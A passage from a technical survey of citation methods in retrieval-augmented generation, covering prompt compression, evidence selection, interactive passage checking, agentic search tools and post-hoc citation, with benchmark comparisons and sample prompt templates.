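| HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | 0.66 → 0.31 | 0.80 → 0.45 |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.49 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.78 → 0.72 |

On QuAC, the answer-quality score was almost as high as before, although grounding had fallen by nearly half. The score measures how similar a response is to the reference answer and barely depends on the source, so a builder who checked only that score would have missed the drop in grounding. Mistral-7B scored 0.83 with no source text.

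The two HotpotQA rows suggest removing irrelevant paragraphs before shortening the rest. When Łajewska and colleagues did this, shortening did not reduce grounding, and it lowered answer quality much less than it did without that first step. Part of the reason is that LLMLingua then had less text to cut.

They also found that shortened demonstrations can be worse than none. On a set of math problems, Mistral-7B scored 0.48 with full demonstrations, 0.44 without any, and 0.31 with demonstrations that LLMLingua had shortened. If a prompt is too long, dropping a whole demonstration makes more sense than shortening one.

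Mody reports that Li, Peng and Chen (2026) examined citations directly. They shortened ASQA passages for Self-RAG, a model fine-tuned to control its own retrieval, either with LLMLingua-2 or by keeping only the beginning of the text. Both methods degraded the citations more than the answers. Self-RAG isn't a frozen model in the sense used here, but the result agrees with those of Mody and of Łajewska and colleagues.

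Keeping whole sentences avoids broken grammar, but a sentence can still depend on one that the program removed. *Relevant but Incomplete* uses the term "referential dangling" for shortened text that still contains the answer but no longer identifies the person or thing it is about. This happens because most methods score each sentence or token separately and keep the best ones. Restoring the missing text recovered much of the lost accuracy on multi-step questions. The 2023 snippet prompt addressed the same problem by instructing ChatGPT to replace pronouns and other references with names.

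### Evidence cards at TREC 2025

Recent systems have continued to use short summaries with source links. In their entry for TREC 2025, Li and Yu, in *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*, call them evidence cards. The organizers supplied up to 100 retrieved segments for each topic, and the system worked as follows:

1. A program selects 24 segments one by one. It favors segments that match the question, contain words not yet covered, or come from a new website.
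2. Two small models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, reduce each segment to a card of one or two sentences and at most 55 words.
3. A larger model writes six to ten sentences from the cards and cites at least one card in each.
4. A program compares the words of each sentence with the cards, repairs weak citations and trims the answer.

The final answer cites the original segments, but step 4 checks the sentences against the cards. If a card omits an exception, as in the salmonella example, a sentence that repeats the error will pass.

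The system scored 0.35 for covering the most important facts and 0.51 for covering the topic more broadly. A simpler version scored 0.18 and 0.37. It used the same 24 segments, but a program made its cards by copying sentences from them, and simple rules instead of a language model assembled the answer. The comparison therefore can't show how much the cards contributed, and most of the gain may come from having a good model write the answer.

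The citation scores are inconclusive too. The card system scored 0.578 for citation support, and the simpler version has no reported score. After the same extra rewriting step, the card system scored 0.690 and the simpler version 0.843, but these averages cover different sets of 14 and 17 topics. Copied sentences may well be easier to cite correctly than rewritten ones. The coverage scores also come from only 20 topics and an automatic judge.

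### Selecting sentences by number

A model can choose evidence without rewriting it. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) splits the retrieved documents into numbered sentences and has a model return only the numbers of the useful ones. A program then copies those sentences from the documents. The model can still choose the wrong sentences, but it can't misquote or invent one, and each copied sentence is linked to its exact source.

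The extractor in S2G-RAG is a prompted Llama-3-8B model, so the technique works with frozen models. S2G-RAG answered 43.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for an earlier system that used the same search method and answering model. S2G-RAG also has a trained component that decides when to search again, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of sentence numbers. Li and colleagues scored the answers but not citations.

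The prompt below applies the idea to one passage at a time. It adds rules against the two losses described above (missing references and missing exceptions). Nobody has tested this exact wording.

```
Below are a question and a passage with numbered sentences.
List the numbers of all sentences that help to answer the
question, even if they give only part of the answer.
```

- If a chosen sentence is unclear without another sentence
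  (for example, because it says "it" or "the city"), list
  that sentence too.
- If another sentence gives an exception, a condition or a
  date for a chosen sentence, list that sentence too.
- Write only the numbers, separated by commas. If no sentence
  helps, write 0.

QUESTION
{question}

PASSAGE: {title}
1. {sentence}
2. {sentence}
3. {sentence}
```

The program copies the chosen sentences in their original order, marks the gaps between them, and puts the result in the main prompt under the passage's usual ID. When the answer cites that ID, the reader sees the full passage with the chosen sentences highlighted. Any automatic check of the citation should also use the full passage.

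The methods differ in how far back a citation can lead:

| Short version | What a citation leads back to |
|---|---|
| Summary or snippet of one passage | That passage |
| Evidence card | One retrieved segment |
| Sentences selected by number | The exact sentences |
| One summary of several passages, with no record kept | Only the summary |
| LLMLingua-2 output | Only the shortened text, unless the program records where each word came from |

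With interactive checking, the model itself can also go back to the full text.

### When shortening is worth the cost

Shortening 100-word passages usually isn't worth it with a current model. Ten full passages with their titles take about 1,600 tokens. Summarizing them in separate calls requires a model to read about 2,400 tokens before the main call, because each summary call includes the instruction and the question as well as the passage. The summaries also depend on the question, so the system can't reuse them for other questions.

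Shortening a prompt also takes time, and *Prompt Compression in the Wild* notes that it helps only if it takes less time than it saves later. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a benchmark of 30,000 queries in which LLMLingua made the whole process up to 18% faster when the prompt's length, the amount of shortening and the hardware were well matched. Outside this narrow range, the shortening could take up most of the time. Removing exact duplicates from the search results is a quicker first step and loses no information.

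Shortening is easier to justify when the sources are long, or when a cheap model can shorten them for an expensive one. *BRIEF-Pro* (2026) describes a trained summarizer for texts of more than 10,000 words that lets the user set the number of sentences in the summary. With a 70-billion-parameter model writing the answers, it shortened texts to 1/32 of their length, while LongLLMLingua, a relative of LLMLingua, shortened them to 1/9. BRIEF-Pro's question-answering results were still 4.67% better on average, and it used 23% as much computation. These scores measure the answers, not how easily readers can check the summaries. To make a summary of a long text checkable, every sentence needs a link to its source.

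Checking citations also takes tokens. On ASQA, Mody found that writing an answer from the full text and checking it against the cited sources took an average of 1,169 tokens. Using extracted sentences instead reduced this to 389, not counting extraction.

A system can also shorten only the less important sources. *SARA*, by Jin, Sharma and colleagues, keeps a few passages as ordinary text to preserve details and compresses other material into vectors, lists of numbers that the model receives in place of words. A text prompt can't include such vectors, but it can include the top few passages in full and only selected sentences from the rest, so that the passages most likely to be cited keep their dates and exceptions.

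## Letting the model open passages or search while it writes

A summary can leave out an exception, as in the salmonella example, and the model writing the answer can't tell. With interactive checking, the model works from summaries or snippets but can open the full text of a passage before writing a sentence about it.

### Interactive checking step by step

In the 2023 version by Gao and colleagues, called INTERACT, the prompt contains the question, short versions of the top ten passages, and an instruction that explains three commands. The program then runs a loop:

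1. The model writes a command.
2. If the command is "Check" with the numbers of up to three passages, the program adds their full text to the prompt. The model's next command has to be "Output".
3. If the command is "Output" with a sentence and its citations, the program adds the sentence to the answer and removes the full text from the prompt.
4. If the command is "End", the program returns the answer.

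Gao and colleagues forced an Output after each Check because models otherwise made too many checks in a row. The limit of three passages keeps the prompt within the context window. The short versions stay in the prompt, so the model can reopen a passage for a later sentence.

In the paper's example about American independence, passages 1 and 2 cover the declaration and passage 3 covers the Treaty of Paris. The table shows the estimated amount of source text in the context window after each step, assuming a total of 370 tokens for ten short versions with their titles and 150 tokens for each full passage.

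| The model writes | The program's response | Source text in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Shows ten short versions | 370 tokens |
| Check 1 and 2 | Adds the full text of 1 and 2 | 670 |
| Output: the declaration, citing 1 and 2 | Removes the full text of 1 and 2 | 370 |
| Check 3 | Adds the full text of 3 | 520 |
| Output: the treaty, citing 3 | Removes the full text of 3 | 370 |
| End | Returns the answer | |

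Ten full passages would take about 1,600 tokens. The saving requires extra calls, because each command changes the prompt. This answer takes five calls instead of one, and every call has to process the instruction, the demonstrations and the short versions again.

### What checking gained in 2023

The table shows ChatGPT's scores with short versions alone, then with checking added. Length is in words, or in list items for QAMPARI.

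| Dataset and short version | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, summaries | 43.3 → 39.1 | 68.9 → 73.4 | 61.8 → 66.5 | 50 → 34 |
| QAMPARI, snippets | 24.5 → 21.9 | 22.9 → 21.9 | 24.9 → 23.4 | 7.2 → 6.7 |
| ELI5, snippets | 14.3 → 13.3 | 50.4 → 47.8 | 45.0 → 45.0 | 100 → 100 |

Gao and colleagues concluded that letting the model check the full text of passages brought no improvement. They suggested that the full text offered limited benefit and that the models of the time were not good at working interactively.

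For ASQA, whether this conclusion holds depends on the baseline. Checking raised citation recall by 4.5 points over summaries alone, while recall varied by less than a point between runs. This recovered nearly all of the recall lost by using summaries. But checking was no better on correctness, recall or precision than giving the model five full passages in a single call, and it took more calls.

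It's also unclear how much of the gain in citation recall came from reading the full text. The answers became a third shorter, and a model can raise its average recall by leaving out the sentences that are hardest to support. Shorter answers would also explain much of the loss in correctness. On ELI5, where the answers stayed the same length, citation recall did not rise. This is consistent with shorter answers contributing to the gain, but doesn't prove it, because the ELI5 test used snippets and the ASQA test used summaries.

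### Searching while writing

Another of the 2023 methods, INLINESEARCH, shows the model no passages at first. The model can write "Search" with a few keywords, and the program returns the full text of the best match. The model then writes a sentence with "Output", the program removes the passage, and the model searches again or ends the answer. The two searches in the example for the independence question are "Declaration of Independence" and "Treaty of Paris".

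The program searches only the 100 passages that the retriever already found for the question. A short query such as "Treaty of Paris" leaves out the rest of the question, so searching the whole collection gave worse results.

This method needs the least space, about 160 tokens of source text at a time, but it did worse than five full passages on most measures:

| Dataset | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Length |
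|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 → 32.4 | 73.6 → 58.3 | 72.5 → 58.2 | 40 → 24 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 → 17.2 | 20.5 → 14.9 | 20.9 → 14.9 | 5.0 → 6.7 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 → 13.4 | 51.1 → 45.6 | 50.0 → 43.7 | 92 → 103 |

Gao and colleagues write that full passages gave more correct answers on ASQA and ELI5, but their scores show this for ASQA and QAMPARI. On ASQA, ChatGPT did worse with searches than with no passages (38.3), although its answers without passages were also much longer.

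After reading some of the outputs, the researchers concluded that it is hard for a model to ask detailed questions before seeing any passages. In the independence question, for example, a model has to know that the Treaty of Paris matters before it can search for it. If it remembers only 1776, it has no reason to look for 1783, whereas a model that sees the top five passages may come across the treaty by chance. The researchers suggested giving the model more context in advance or encouraging more detailed and varied queries.

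The design also limited the model to seeing one passage at a time, so it could not compare two sources or easily write a sentence that needed both. On ASQA and QAMPARI, citation recall and precision were almost identical, as happens when nearly every sentence has exactly one citation.

### Tools that search, open and find

In 2023, ChatGPT had to learn the commands for opening passages or searching from an instruction and two demonstrations. Developers now train many models to use tools by writing structured requests that a program carries out, so a model may already have practice deciding when to search and what to read, without any further training.

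Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a typical set of tools for company documents:

- **Search** takes up to five queries at once and returns up to ten results for each, with a title, a short excerpt and an ID that the model can cite.
- **Find** looks for words inside one document and returns up to two matching passages for each search term.
- **Open** shows up to 1,800 numbered lines of a document, starting wherever the model chooses.
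- **Summarize** lets the model record its findings when the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens and list the sources it still needs. The program then removes the text of the others.

This is close to INTERACT, with search excerpts serving as the short versions of passages and Open replacing Check. The main differences are that the model can change its query after seeing the results and that opened text stays available for much longer than one sentence.

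Some tools that appear to open a page return another model's output instead of the page's text. In a setup that *CORE* (2026) reproduces, the "visit" tool gives a second model up to 95,000 tokens of a document, and that model returns the information the main model requested. The main model never sees the document itself, so its citations carry the same risk as citations based on summaries.

### Search excerpts against opened pages

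The most direct test of letting models open documents comes from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of 830 hard research questions and about 100,000 documents. Its standard search tool returns the first 512 tokens of each of five results, but the documents average more than 5,000 words. The researchers ran two models with this tool alone, then added a tool that returns a whole document.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches per question | Documents opened per question |
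|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, excerpts only | 35.4% | 8.7 | |
| GPT-4.1, with full documents | 43.6% | 10.0 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, excerpts only | 10.4% | 0.9 | |
| Qwen3-32B, with full documents | 11.7% | 1.0 | 0.27 |

GPT-4.1 gained eight points by opening fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, rarely opened anything and gained little.

The benchmark scored citations only for the runs with excerpts. Of the documents GPT-4.1 cited, 58.5% were among those people had labeled as evidence, and it cited 28.2% of all the labeled documents. OpenAI's o3, which searched about 24 times per question, scored 91.8% and 56.2% on the same measures. These scores measure whether a model cited the right documents, but not whether each sentence had support.

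*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examined whether citations supported the answer, using facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after the company had changed its CEO. The model searched once, opened no page, answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's own site.

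In the main comparison, seven model configurations received the same ten search results for each fact and could open any page the researchers had saved. Depending on the configuration, the model opened no pages after 2.6% to 76.0% of searches.

| | No page opened | Cited a page it had opened |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Cited page contradicted the answer | 6.4% | 2.3% |

The models chose when to open a page, so the table doesn't prove that opening pages prevented the errors. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, opened the fewest pages and also made the most citation errors, so the gap partly reflects differences between models. The open model gpt-oss-120b almost always opened a page, yet 3.6% of its answers had a contradicted citation, compared with 1.0% for Luna, which opened pages less often.

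In a second test, Walters and colleagues gave three models 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, either with search tools or with the athlete's current Wikipedia page already in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to choose whether to open it. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 claims with search tools, all without opening anything, and none with the page in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, and for Qwen3-8B from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Some of this improvement probably comes from removing the search results, because about 70% of the sports questions had at least one excerpt naming the old club.

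If a system has already identified the page that contains the answer, it should put that page in the prompt instead of relying on the model to open it.

### One search against repeated searches

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of searching with the same model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then tokens and model calls per question. All rows use BM25, and each search returns up to five results. MuSiQue is a harder dataset of the same kind as HotpotQA.

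| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 29.9 / 1k / 1 | 7.8 / 2k / 1 | 2.2 / 2k / 1 |
| Repeated search, full text of every result | 42.4 / 72k / 37 | 20.9 / 108k / 78 | 13.6 / 142k / 85 |
| Repeated search, model opens whole pages | 43.7 / 20k / 16 | 26.1 / 43k / 29 | 34.7 / 68k / 64 |
| Repeated search, model opens single sections | 41.0 / 13k / 31 | 24.5 / 22k / 50 | 30.6 / 40k / 77 |

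Repeated searching made a large difference on all three, though this model was trained to work this way and may be unusually poor at answering from one search. The second and third rows are a better test of the idea behind INTERACT. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model's score more than doubled and its token use halved when it could choose what to open instead of receiving the full text of every result. In 2023, full passages were only 100 words long, so there was much less text to avoid.

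Opening single sections cut token use by another 35% to 49%, but it lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.1 points and required more calls. Wang and colleagues recovered most or all of the lost accuracy by also letting the model filter results by title, heading or date. Their full system, Sieve, combined this with a second ranking method and beat the best whole-page setup on each dataset by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

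The excerpt in the search results matters too, because the model uses it to decide what to open. Sieve shows about 25 words from the part of the page that shares the most words with the query. Without this excerpt, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, even though the model made more calls. A program can produce such excerpts without a language model, so they need far less computation than the summaries of 2023. Wang and colleagues did not score citations.

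*DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) reports a similar benefit for scientific papers. On 47 complex questions, models that read a paper's header first, then a section, then a specific piece of evidence gave better answers with fewer tokens than models that read full texts. The models that read in stages also used a different search engine, so not all of the gain comes from the staged reading.

Suresh and colleagues measured something closer to citation quality. In their test on BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions from Stack Exchange forums, the model rated the relevance of each document it cited. The score is the share of the known relevant material that its top-rated document covered. A single search scored 8.4%. With all the tools, GPT-5-mini scored 43.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.6%. The 8.4% baseline exaggerates the benefit of the tools, because the company search engine behind them favors speed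 over ranking quality. The best dense retriever they compared reached 27.8% with one search, so 22 points is a fairer estimate of Claude's gain than 41.

The tools helped less when a question had many relevant documents. On the part of BRIGHT with about seven relevant documents per question, neither model scored above 7.1%. The top-rated document can cover only a small part of the evidence there, but Suresh and colleagues also found that their system was better at reading a few documents deeply than at collecting many. The system is therefore a poor fit for list questions like those in QAMPARI.

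### Storing evidence and recalling it by section

A long report may draw on a hundred pages, too many for a model to keep in view while it writes. *WebWeaver* (2025) describes a system that stores the evidence outside the prompt:

1. A planner searches the web. For each useful page, another model writes a summary for the planner and extracts quotations and figures, which the program stores under an ID.
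2. The planner writes an outline that lists the evidence IDs for each section, and revises it as it finds more.
3. A writer takes one section at a time, recalls only the evidence listed for it, and writes the text with citations.
4. The program replaces that evidence with a short placeholder before the writer starts the next section.

This system works like INTERACT on a larger scale. It plans from summaries, writes from fuller evidence, and removes that evidence after use. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, it saved an average of 112 pages and 67,000 tokens of evidence per report and wrote each report in about 25 steps.

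With Claude Sonnet 4, citation accuracy as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro was 93.4% when the writer recalled evidence section by section, and 86.7% when it had all the evidence in its prompt. The section writer also reasons about its evidence before each section, which may account for some of the gain. Still, this is the clearest sign that reading on demand can now improve citations, which it failed to do in most of the 2023 tests.

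WebWeaver's writer retrieves extracts, so it has no access to anything the extracting model left out. The system in *Demystifying deep search* (2025) avoids this by storing complete search results and pages. Its later steps work from summaries, but a model can use an evidence ID to retrieve the original text, as can a separate model that checks the claims. Storing the originals adds little overhead, since they take up space in the prompt only when a model retrieves them.

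### What comes from training and what from the prompt

The same instructions and tools can work well with one model and fail with another. WebWeaver's citation accuracy was 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 78.3% with Qwen3-235B, 66.1% with gpt-oss-120b and 25.0% with Qwen3-30B. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on about 6,400 recordings of a stronger model using the system, its accuracy rose to 85.9%, so its low score was due more to a lack of training in this way of working than to its size.

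*BrowseComp-Plus* measures reading and searching separately. When Qwen3-32B received all the evidence documents in its prompt, it answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, not far behind GPT-4.1 at 93.5%. When it had to search, it answered 10.4% correctly, mostly because it searched only about once per question. This supports Gao and colleagues' guess that the models of 2023 were bad at working interactively, since even a much later model searched badly despite reading well.

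Training for search doesn't always help, however. Search-R1-32B, a model fine-tuned to search, also scored 10.4% on the benchmark, and its answers contained no citations. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high, with no change to its weights, improved its score from 24.9% to 42.9% and increased its searches from about 2 per question to 18.

For small models without such training, a prompt alone may not be enough. Li and colleagues compared several methods, all using Llama-3-8B as the answering model and the same dense retriever. FLARE is a prompting method that searches when the model is unsure of the words it is about to write. S2G-RAG uses a separate trained model with 3 billion weights to control the searches and describe what evidence is missing. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

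| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 55.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| One retrieval | 58.8 | 25.1 | 10.6 |
| FLARE | 55.8 | 19.7 | 25.8 |
| S2G-RAG | 71.1 | 42.0 | 39.0 |

FLARE scored almost the same as no retrieval. S2G-RAG scored much higher without training the answering model, so developers who can't train their main model may still be able to train a small one to control the searches. Some of S2G-RAG's lead also comes from its sentence selection, but how much is unknown.

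Even with a capable model, changes to the tools and the prompt can matter greatly. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases with OpenAI's search tool, but in only 9.9% with the tools that Walters and colleagues built. The model weights were the same in both settings, though the mix of prompts differed somewhat. OpenAI's tool returned about 23 results per search instead of ten, which may have made the model less likely to open a page.

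Walters and colleagues also tried repeating the full question and instructions after each page the model opened. They tested this on tasks where a model had failed to spot the one outdated line in a list of facts. The repetition corrected 41 of 157 failures, though the share ranged from 4.5% to 57.1% across models. This change is easy to test.

### The cost of reading on demand

In Suresh and colleagues' tests, models with the tools used 2.6 times as many tokens as with a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. The models made between four and five tool calls per question on BRIGHT. When GPT-5-mini could send only one query per search, it needed 6.8 calls instead of 4.8 to reach about the same score, so allowing several queries at once is an easy way to reduce calls.

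Token counts can understate how much text the model processes. Wang and colleagues count each piece of text once in their comparison, but the model receives the whole conversation again at every call. If a conversation grows evenly to 68,000 tokens over 64 calls, the model processes an average of 34,000 tokens per call, or about 2.2 million in total. Many providers charge less for repeated text, but the user still has to wait for 64 calls.

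Tools that let the model open passages or search while it writes are rarely worthwhile for 100-word passages but make more sense for long documents. The filings in FinanceBench average about 117,000 tokens each, so a prompt can't hold many of them. GPT-5-mini answered 92% of FinanceBench questions correctly with the tools, close to the 94% it reached when it received the right pages directly.

Suresh and colleagues send simple questions to an ordinary single search and only complex ones to the tools. They also stop the loop after 15 rounds and make the model answer with what it has found. For cited answers, a builder could let the model cite only sources it has opened. The program can track which sources the model opens, reject citations to any others, and prompt the model to open those sources before citing them.

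## Choosing evidence before writing or adding citations afterwards

In most of the methods so far, the model writes a sentence and its citation in the same step. A system can instead choose the evidence first and write from it, or finish the answer and then look for citations.

### Three orders of work for one question

Suppose the answer to the independence question has two sentences, one about the declaration and one about the treaty.

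| Order | Calls | What each call sees | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while writing | One | The question and all the passages | A citation on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence, or no citation |
| Evidence first | One to select evidence, one to plan, one per sentence | All the passages; then the passages with the selected text marked; then the evidence for one sentence and the sentences already written | A fact that the first call missed is missing from the answer |
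| Citations afterwards | One to write, then one search or call per sentence | The question, with or without passages; then one finished sentence and the candidate passages | A sentence that no passage supports gets the passage most similar to it |

Choosing evidence first takes four calls in this example. If the first call selects only the line about July 2, 1776, the answer will probably leave out the treaty, however good the later calls are. If citations are added afterwards, the draft might correctly name the Treaty of Paris and the year 1783, and a search might then attach passage 2 because it mentions the same year.

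### Selecting the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, tested this order with Google's Gemini:

1. The model receives the question and the documents and copies out the spans of text that answer the question. A program looks for each span in the documents and drops any it can't find.
2. The program marks the remaining spans in the documents and cuts off each document after its last marked span. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
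3. For each group, a new call receives the documents with only that group's spans marked, along with the sentences already written, and writes the next sentence.

Step 3 looks for the sentence *s*ᵢ₊₁ with the highest probability *p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁), where *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the group of spans for that sentence. The group also becomes the sentence's citation, so the model doesn't have to choose one after writing. The citation is incomplete if the model also uses a fact from the unmarked text around the spans.

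The 2023 snippet method also selects text before writing, but the model then receives all the snippets at once and chooses its citations as it writes.

A shorter version merges steps 2 and 3 into one call. The model lists the spans for each sentence, then writes the sentences. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer.

The table compares both versions with the 2023 full-passage prompt on two tasks: answering questions from the LFQA (long-form question answering) dataset and summarizing several news articles. "Supported" is the share of sentences that the entailment model TRUE classified as supported.

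| Task | Method | Overlap with reference (ROUGE-L) | Supported | Cited text per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2023 prompt | 35.2 | 49.8% | 2,153 tokens |
| Questions | Three steps | 35.8 | 78.7% | 65 tokens |
| Questions | Plan and write in one call | 38.6 | 89.3% | 48 tokens |
| Summaries | 2023 prompt | 20.3 | 88.7% | 844 tokens |
| Summaries | Three steps | 16.7 | 79.5% | 93 tokens |
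| Summaries | Plan and write in one call | 19.5 | 72.8% | 75 tokens |

Selecting evidence first greatly improved support when the task was answering questions, without making the answers less like the reference answers, but support fell on summaries. The 2023 prompt cited whole articles, which are more likely than short spans to contain every detail of a sentence. Short spans are much easier to check, though. Slobodkin and colleagues report that the short spans cut fact-checking effort by more than half.

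Part of the gain on questions came from citing a source for every sentence. The 2023 prompt left 26.9% of sentences uncited, while both evidence-first versions left none.

### Quotations or a plan before the answer

A single prompt can also have the model quote its evidence before making a claim. Language models write from left to right, so a quotation can influence a claim only if it comes first. The FullCite system instead had models quote a document after every claim, when the quotation could support the claim but no longer change it.

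The prompt below combines the plan from the shorter version above with numbered source sentences, so the model doesn't have to copy any text. Nobody has tested this exact wording.

```
Below are a question and numbered sentences from several
sources.

A writer can prompt the model to plan its answer first, with one line for each sentence it will write, giving the numbers of the source sentences it will use. If a source sentence says "it" or "she", the model should also include the sentence that gives the name. It should include any exceptions too.

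Then write "ANSWER", followed by one sentence for each line of the plan, in the same order. In each sentence, use only the sources on that line. Do not add citations.

QUESTION
{question}

SOURCES
S1. {sentence}
S2. {sentence}
S3. {sentence}
```

The program copies the numbers from each line of the plan to the matching sentence of the answer. If the plan and the answer have different lengths, it runs the prompt again. The model can still depart from its plan, because it sees all the sources while writing.

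### Writing the answer as a program

In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) close this gap by hiding the other sources. The model first receives the question and the numbered source sentences, then writes a short program with one line for each sentence of the answer. Each line names an editing operation, the source sentences to use and, optionally, an instruction. The main operations are paraphrasing a sentence, shortening it, and fusing several sentences into one. An operation can also take another's output as input.

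A separate call then carries out each operation. It receives only the instruction and the sentences named in the program. The system cites every source sentence that went into the result.

One question was whether public schools should teach religious education. One line of the program was an instruction to fuse sentence 6, about religion and the advancement of the sciences, with sentence 7, about the spread of calculus and trigonometry with Islam. The resulting sentence cited both. When the same model answered with the 2023 prompt, it put 20 citations, numbered 4 to 23, after one sentence.

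The table compares the 2023 prompt with the program method when both cite whole passages or documents. Correctness is exact-match recall on ASQA and ROUGE-L on LFQA.

| Dataset | Model | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.0 | 62.7 → 87.1 |
| ASQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8 → 46.1 | 72.0 → 80.6 |
| LFQA | GPT-4o | 39.4 → 32.3 | 55.4 → 94.4 |
| LFQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 25.6 → 24.8 | 62.1 → 91.3 |

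The citation gains are large with both models, but the LFQA results come from only 45 questions. Missing citations again explain much of the difference. On ASQA, GPT-4o's citation recall with the 2023 prompt was 63.2, about 37 points below a perfect score, and about 26 of those points were lost because 25.8% of its sentences had no citation. Automatically prompting the model again whenever a sentence lacks a citation might recover some of those points with less computation.

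The drop in correctness on LFQA is probably due to style. The worked example in the 2023 prompt showed the model what an answer should look like, while the program method's example showed only a program. When GPT-4o judged correctness in the version that cites single sentences, the 2023 prompt scored 87.5 and the program method 86.7. Two people who compared 25 answers from each method with the reference answers rated the program method higher, at 4.3 out of 5 versus 3.8.

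Wan and colleagues did not run these checks on ASQA. The program method tended to produce longer answers, which should make it easier to include the short answers used to score ASQA, so its lower score there more likely reflects lost facts.

Citing every input doesn't guarantee that the inputs support the result, because an editing call can add or distort information. According to the entailment model, 85.8% of the editing results followed from their inputs on ASQA and 95.5% on LFQA. The extra calls also increased the time per LFQA question from 3.7 seconds with the 2023 prompt to 12.7 seconds.

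### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested an extreme form of citing afterwards. They gave ChatGPT the instruction and the question but no passages, a setting they called CLOSEDBOOK. Then, in a step called POSTCITE, a dense retriever compared each sentence of the answer with the 100 passages already found for the question and added the closest match as a citation. The table compares the results of this method with those from giving ChatGPT five full passages.

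| Dataset | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 → 38.3 | 73.6 → 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 → 18.6 | 51.1 → 15.5 |

ChatGPT gave more correct answers on ELI5 without any evidence than with retrieved passages. After reading the outputs, Gao and colleagues concluded that irrelevant passages easily distracted the models. The top five ELI5 passages also contained few of the reference claims, and the prompt restricted the model to those passages. ChatGPT scored 21.3 when given passages selected for containing the claims, which was higher than its score from memory.

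The scoring also favors answers from memory. Like the ASQA score, claim recall doesn't penalize false statements, so a long answer can score well even if parts of it are wrong. On QAMPARI, the share of correct items was about the same with and without passages (20.8% and 19.8%), which suggests that ChatGPT found more answers by writing longer lists.

The citations were poor for several reasons. Gao and colleagues found that the answers were often correct but unlike any of the retrieved passages. Even together, the 100 passages contained less than a third of the ELI5 reference claims, so many true sentences probably had no support among them. The retriever selected passages by similarity of meaning and did not check whether they supported the sentence. It also attached only one passage to each sentence, so a sentence that needed two could not be fully supported.

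This test both took away the passages and moved the citations to the end, so it can't show how well ChatGPT would have done if it had written from the passages and cited them afterwards.

A later test had a similar result with a stronger model and a better citation tool. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer without sources and then used Google's Vertex service to find citations for each sentence. Human raters judged only 43.4% of the sentences to be fully supported. About two thirds of the unsupported sentences had no citation at all.

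When this system gave a wrong citation, it was usually because the source shared vocabulary with the sentence. For a sentence about why people use plain English, it cited the style guide of the International Organization for Standardization, which calls for documents that are easy to understand but isn't about plain English.

Worledge and colleagues point out that finding citations for a finished sentence is harder than checking a citation it already has. If a sentence needs two sources together, like the one about the coup in Kinshasa, a program that tests them one at a time will reject both. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of computation, since there are 175 possible sets of one to three passages with 10 candidates and 166,750 with 100. Worledge and colleagues suggest splitting the sentence into smaller claims and finding one source for each, although some of these claims may be only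 implied.

In another approach, Wan and colleagues gave their system a finished answer and had it write a program that would rebuild the answer from the source sentences. The sentences named in the program became the citations. On LFQA's reference answers, this reached a citation F1 of 47.4 for single sentences, compared with 7.8 for prompting the model to find citations and 0.1 for a similarity search. A citation counted as correct only if people had marked that exact sentence as evidence, so a different sentence with the same fact would count as an error.

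### When citing afterwards did better

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing during writing with citing afterwards, and recommends citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. It uses four datasets: ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia). The table shows results for the versions with retrieval, all using Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the score for citing during writing, then the score for citing afterwards.

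| Dataset | "Citation correctness" | "Coverage" |
|---|---|---|
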